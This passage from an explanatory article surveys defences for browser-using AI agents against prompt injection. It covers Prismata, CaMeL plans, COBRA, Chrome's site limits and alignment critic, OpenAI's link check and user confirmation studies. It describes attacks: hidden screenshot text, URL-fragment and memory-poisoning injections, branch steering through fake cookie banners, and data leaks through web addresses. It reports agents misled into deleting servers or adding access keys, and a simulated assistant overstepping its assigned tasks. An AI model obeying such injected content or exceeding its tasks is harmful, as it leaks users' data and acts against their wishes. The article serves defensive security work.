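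Prismata can completely remove pop-up advertisements, which most tasks don't need. A hostile review is harder to deal with when the user wants the best-reviewed product, because the agent has to read it. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that a fake review could still influence which product the agent buys.

Prismata filters only text, so faint words in a screenshot would still reach an agent that works from images. Its final check covers only actions aimed at page elements, which excludes commands to open a new URL, so leaks through URLs need a separate control.

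### CaMeL: a plan that a web page can't rewrite

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading. A planner model first writes a complete program from the user's request. A second, quarantined model then extracts the information the program needs from untrusted content, but it can't add steps to the program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts this design to agents that operate a screen.

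Suppose a user asks an agent to add a certain kettle to their basket if it costs no more than £40. The planner might write this program:

1. Open the shop and search for the kettle.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether a cookie banner is visible. If so, find the "Reject" button and click it.
3. Ask for the kettle's price.
4. If the price is £40 or less, find "Add to basket" and click it. Otherwise, stop and tell the user.

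A product review might contain instructions to open the user's email. The quarantined model could be misled by them, but the program has no step that opens email. The attacker can't add one, because the planner never reads the page.

The attacker can still influence the answers that the program uses. An advertisement could imitate a cookie banner, so that the agent clicks it in the second step and opens the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among paths that are already in the plan. Their fake banner worked when the agent had no extra defence. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped the attack in simple image advertisements but not in HTML5 ones, whose code the attacker could also disguise.

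#### Why open-ended browsing is difficult

The planner has to prepare for screens it can't see. On AgentDojo, where agents use named tools such as "send email", CaMeL's plans averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. For the screen-based tasks, they averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, and about half the steps were fallbacks that never ran. Some requests, such as "do whatever this email says", can't be planned this way because the necessary steps are in the untrusted text.

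Under this design, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 57% of its usual performance when it had five attempts at each task, but only 28% on the first attempt. The first-attempt figure is more relevant to browsing, because a failed attempt may already have sent a message or placed an order.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that a fixed plan barely reduced branch steering, which succeeded in 94.4% of test cases against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against an agent with a fixed plan. The team's system, COBRA, also fixes the sites, operations and values that each branch may use, then checks outgoing web requests against those limits. It blocked all 199 attacks in the benchmark and completed 97% as many harmless tasks as the agent with only a plan. The perfect blocking rate is less informative than it looks, because the team built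 the benchmark to test COBRA's components and the attacker couldn't adapt to the plan.

COBRA's results on attacks from WASP are more useful for judging ordinary browser controls. When COBRA could only restrict which sites the agent contacted, it stopped all five attacks that used another site and none of the 14 that stayed on the same site. In one of those 14, the user wanted to comment on a GitLab issue, and the injection made the agent add a key that gives access to a software project instead. Both requests went to GitLab, but COBRA could distinguish them when it had a list of the operations each site offers. With that list, it stopped all 19 attacks.

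Few sites publish such lists. The team's crawler produced usable ones for about 70% of the tasks it tried, but someone would have to review them and keep them up to date. COBRA also makes agents less capable. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 general computer tasks without it and 38.8% with it.

### Chrome's limits on sites and actions

Chrome is designed to restrict its Gemini agent to sites relevant to the task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of origins. The agent can read pages from read-only origins and can also click and type on read-writable ones.

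For example, a user might ask the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and add them to a supermarket basket. The recipe site could be read-only and the supermarket read-writable, while the user's email would be on neither list. If a comment under the recipe leads the agent to try to open the email, a separate check determines whether the email site is relevant to the task. This check doesn't read web content, so the comment can't influence it directly. Chrome also withholds frames from unrelated origins, which would remove many advertisements from the agent's context.

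A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares a description of each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto the action. After a veto, the planning model tries again, and after repeated failures it returns control to the user. Chrome's critic receives no unfiltered page content, whereas DeAction's checker reads the screenshot, so an attacker can try to deceive it. Without the full page, Chrome's critic has less context for judging unusual but legitimate actions. Some of the attacker's wording could also still reach it, because the description comes from a model that may already have been deceived.

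Google initially released a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable list. Parker gives no attack success rates. The COBRA tests show that site limits alone can't stop an attack that stays on a permitted site, so the critic has to catch those attacks. It may not always do so, since Zenity made Gemini in Chrome delete rented servers in August 2026. Zenity also had trouble making Gemini open a malicious address. Chrome's controls should prevent this, but the reports don't say what stopped it.

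### OpenAI's check on web addresses

An agent can leak data just by opening a URL that contains the data, as in Brave's screenshot attack on Comet. Its reply to the user may still look normal. In 480 runs with a small open model, *Silent Egress* found that a malicious page made the agent send out private data about 89% of the time. Checks on the agent's reply missed 95% of the successful attacks.

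OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), published in January, describes a check on the request itself:

1. A crawler records addresses that it finds on the public web. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. Before the agent automatically opens an address, software looks for exactly that address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent can open it.
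4. If it isn't, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to continue.

An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites, partly because many trusted sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere. Such a list would also produce frequent warnings, and people learn to click through those without thinking.

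The exact match also causes some friction, because a shared document or a new page of search results may have an address that no public crawler has recorded. In March, OpenAI described a related check that looks for information from the conversation in an outgoing request. If it finds any, it blocks the request or shows the user what the agent would send.

These checks would probably have stopped Brave's screenshot attack, but they wouldn't have stopped its earlier one, in which the agent posted a sign-in code as a Reddit comment. OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the URL itself. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, concludes that attacks have become more complex but the problem isn't solved.

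### Do people read what they approve?

Browsers often ask the user to confirm risky actions. Chrome requires confirmation before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never receives. The agent also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages. Confirmation works only if the user considers the request, and the evidence on whether users do so is discouraging.

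Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users weren't reading them. In a more convincing controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers take part in a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

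The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was explaining why it had made automatic checking the default. Even so, the fall during a session is what one would expect from tired users.

People outside the software industry also approve actions they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant, and seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the extra actions. They allowed a call to the airport 88% of the time but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time, so many of them were clearly reading the descriptions. The study tested overeager actions rather than attacks. A skilled attacker would also try to make a harmful action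 look helpful.

Yan asked another group to set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. This group blocked only about 40% of the extra actions, compared with about 60% for people asked to approve each action. Setting rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study doesn't establish the reason.

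Poorly worded approval requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from habit or fatigue.

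A browser should therefore ask rarely and show the details that matter, such as the recipient and the amount. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected plans for reasons unrelated to security, but they were at least considering the plans. According to Anthropic, the side panel for Claude in Chrome now approves actions automatically by default and asks only when necessary. Users can choose instead to approve every action or to skip approvals altogether.

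### Site permissions and logged-out browsing

Site permissions let the user decide where an agent may work. When Anthropic launched Claude for Chrome in August 2025, users could grant or revoke access to each site, and Anthropic blocked some high-risk categories of sites. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the safeguards together cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, but does not report how much site permissions contributed.

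Anthropic advises people to start with sites they trust and avoid sites that show content from unknown users. This is sensible, but it rules out forums and most shops with reviews.

Logged-out browsing limits what the agent can reach. In Brave's first Comet attack, the agent could read the code only because the user was signed in to Gmail. In a separate session with no accounts, it would have found only a sign-in page. This protection doesn't depend on the model or on the user's attention, so it is a good default for research and price comparisons. It doesn't work for tasks that need an account, such as answering email, and it doesn't protect private details the user has typed into the request.

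### The measures applied to three attacks

The table applies each measure to three attacks from earlier sections:

- **Screenshot:** faint text tells the agent to read the user's email address on an account page and send it out in a web address.
- **Fragment:** text after the # tells the agent to send the user's bank details to the attacker's site, or to give the user a false support number.
- **Memory:** a saved note contains a false invoice address, and the user later asks the agent to email an invoice.

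The entries follow from how each measure works. They aren't test results.

| Measure | Screenshot | Fragment | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismata | Stops clicks outside the task; leaves the leak through the address | Stops clicks outside the task; leaves the leak and the false number | Leaves the email, because the task needs the "Send" button |
| CaMeL-style plan | Stops the unplanned visit to the account page; leaves false answers | Stops the leak if the planner never reads the fragment; leaves the false number | Stops the email only if the software treats the memory as untrusted |
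| Chrome's site limits and critic | Stop the visit to an unrelated site; leave some actions on permitted sites | Stop the leak to an unrelated site; leave the false number | Leave the email, which fits the task |
| OpenAI's link check | Blocks or flags the leak; leaves data posted in a comment | Blocks or flags the leak; leaves the false number | Leaves the email |
| Confirmation | Stops the leak if the user notices the strange address | Stops the leak if the user notices; leaves the false number | Stops the email if the user spots the wrong recipient |
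| Site permissions | Stop the leak to a site without permission; leave actions on permitted sites | Stop the leak to a site without permission; leave the false number | Leave the email |
| Logged-out browsing | Hides the account page; leaves details already in the context | Hides the bank details; leaves the false number | Prevents the email, but also the user's task |

None of the measures stops the agent from giving the user a false support number, because the agent only has to write a reply. Removing the URL fragment from the model's context would stop the attack earlier.

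The false invoice address gets past most of the measures because the user did ask the agent to send an invoice. A confirmation that shows only the address relies on the user remembering the right one, so the confirmation should also show where the saved address came from.
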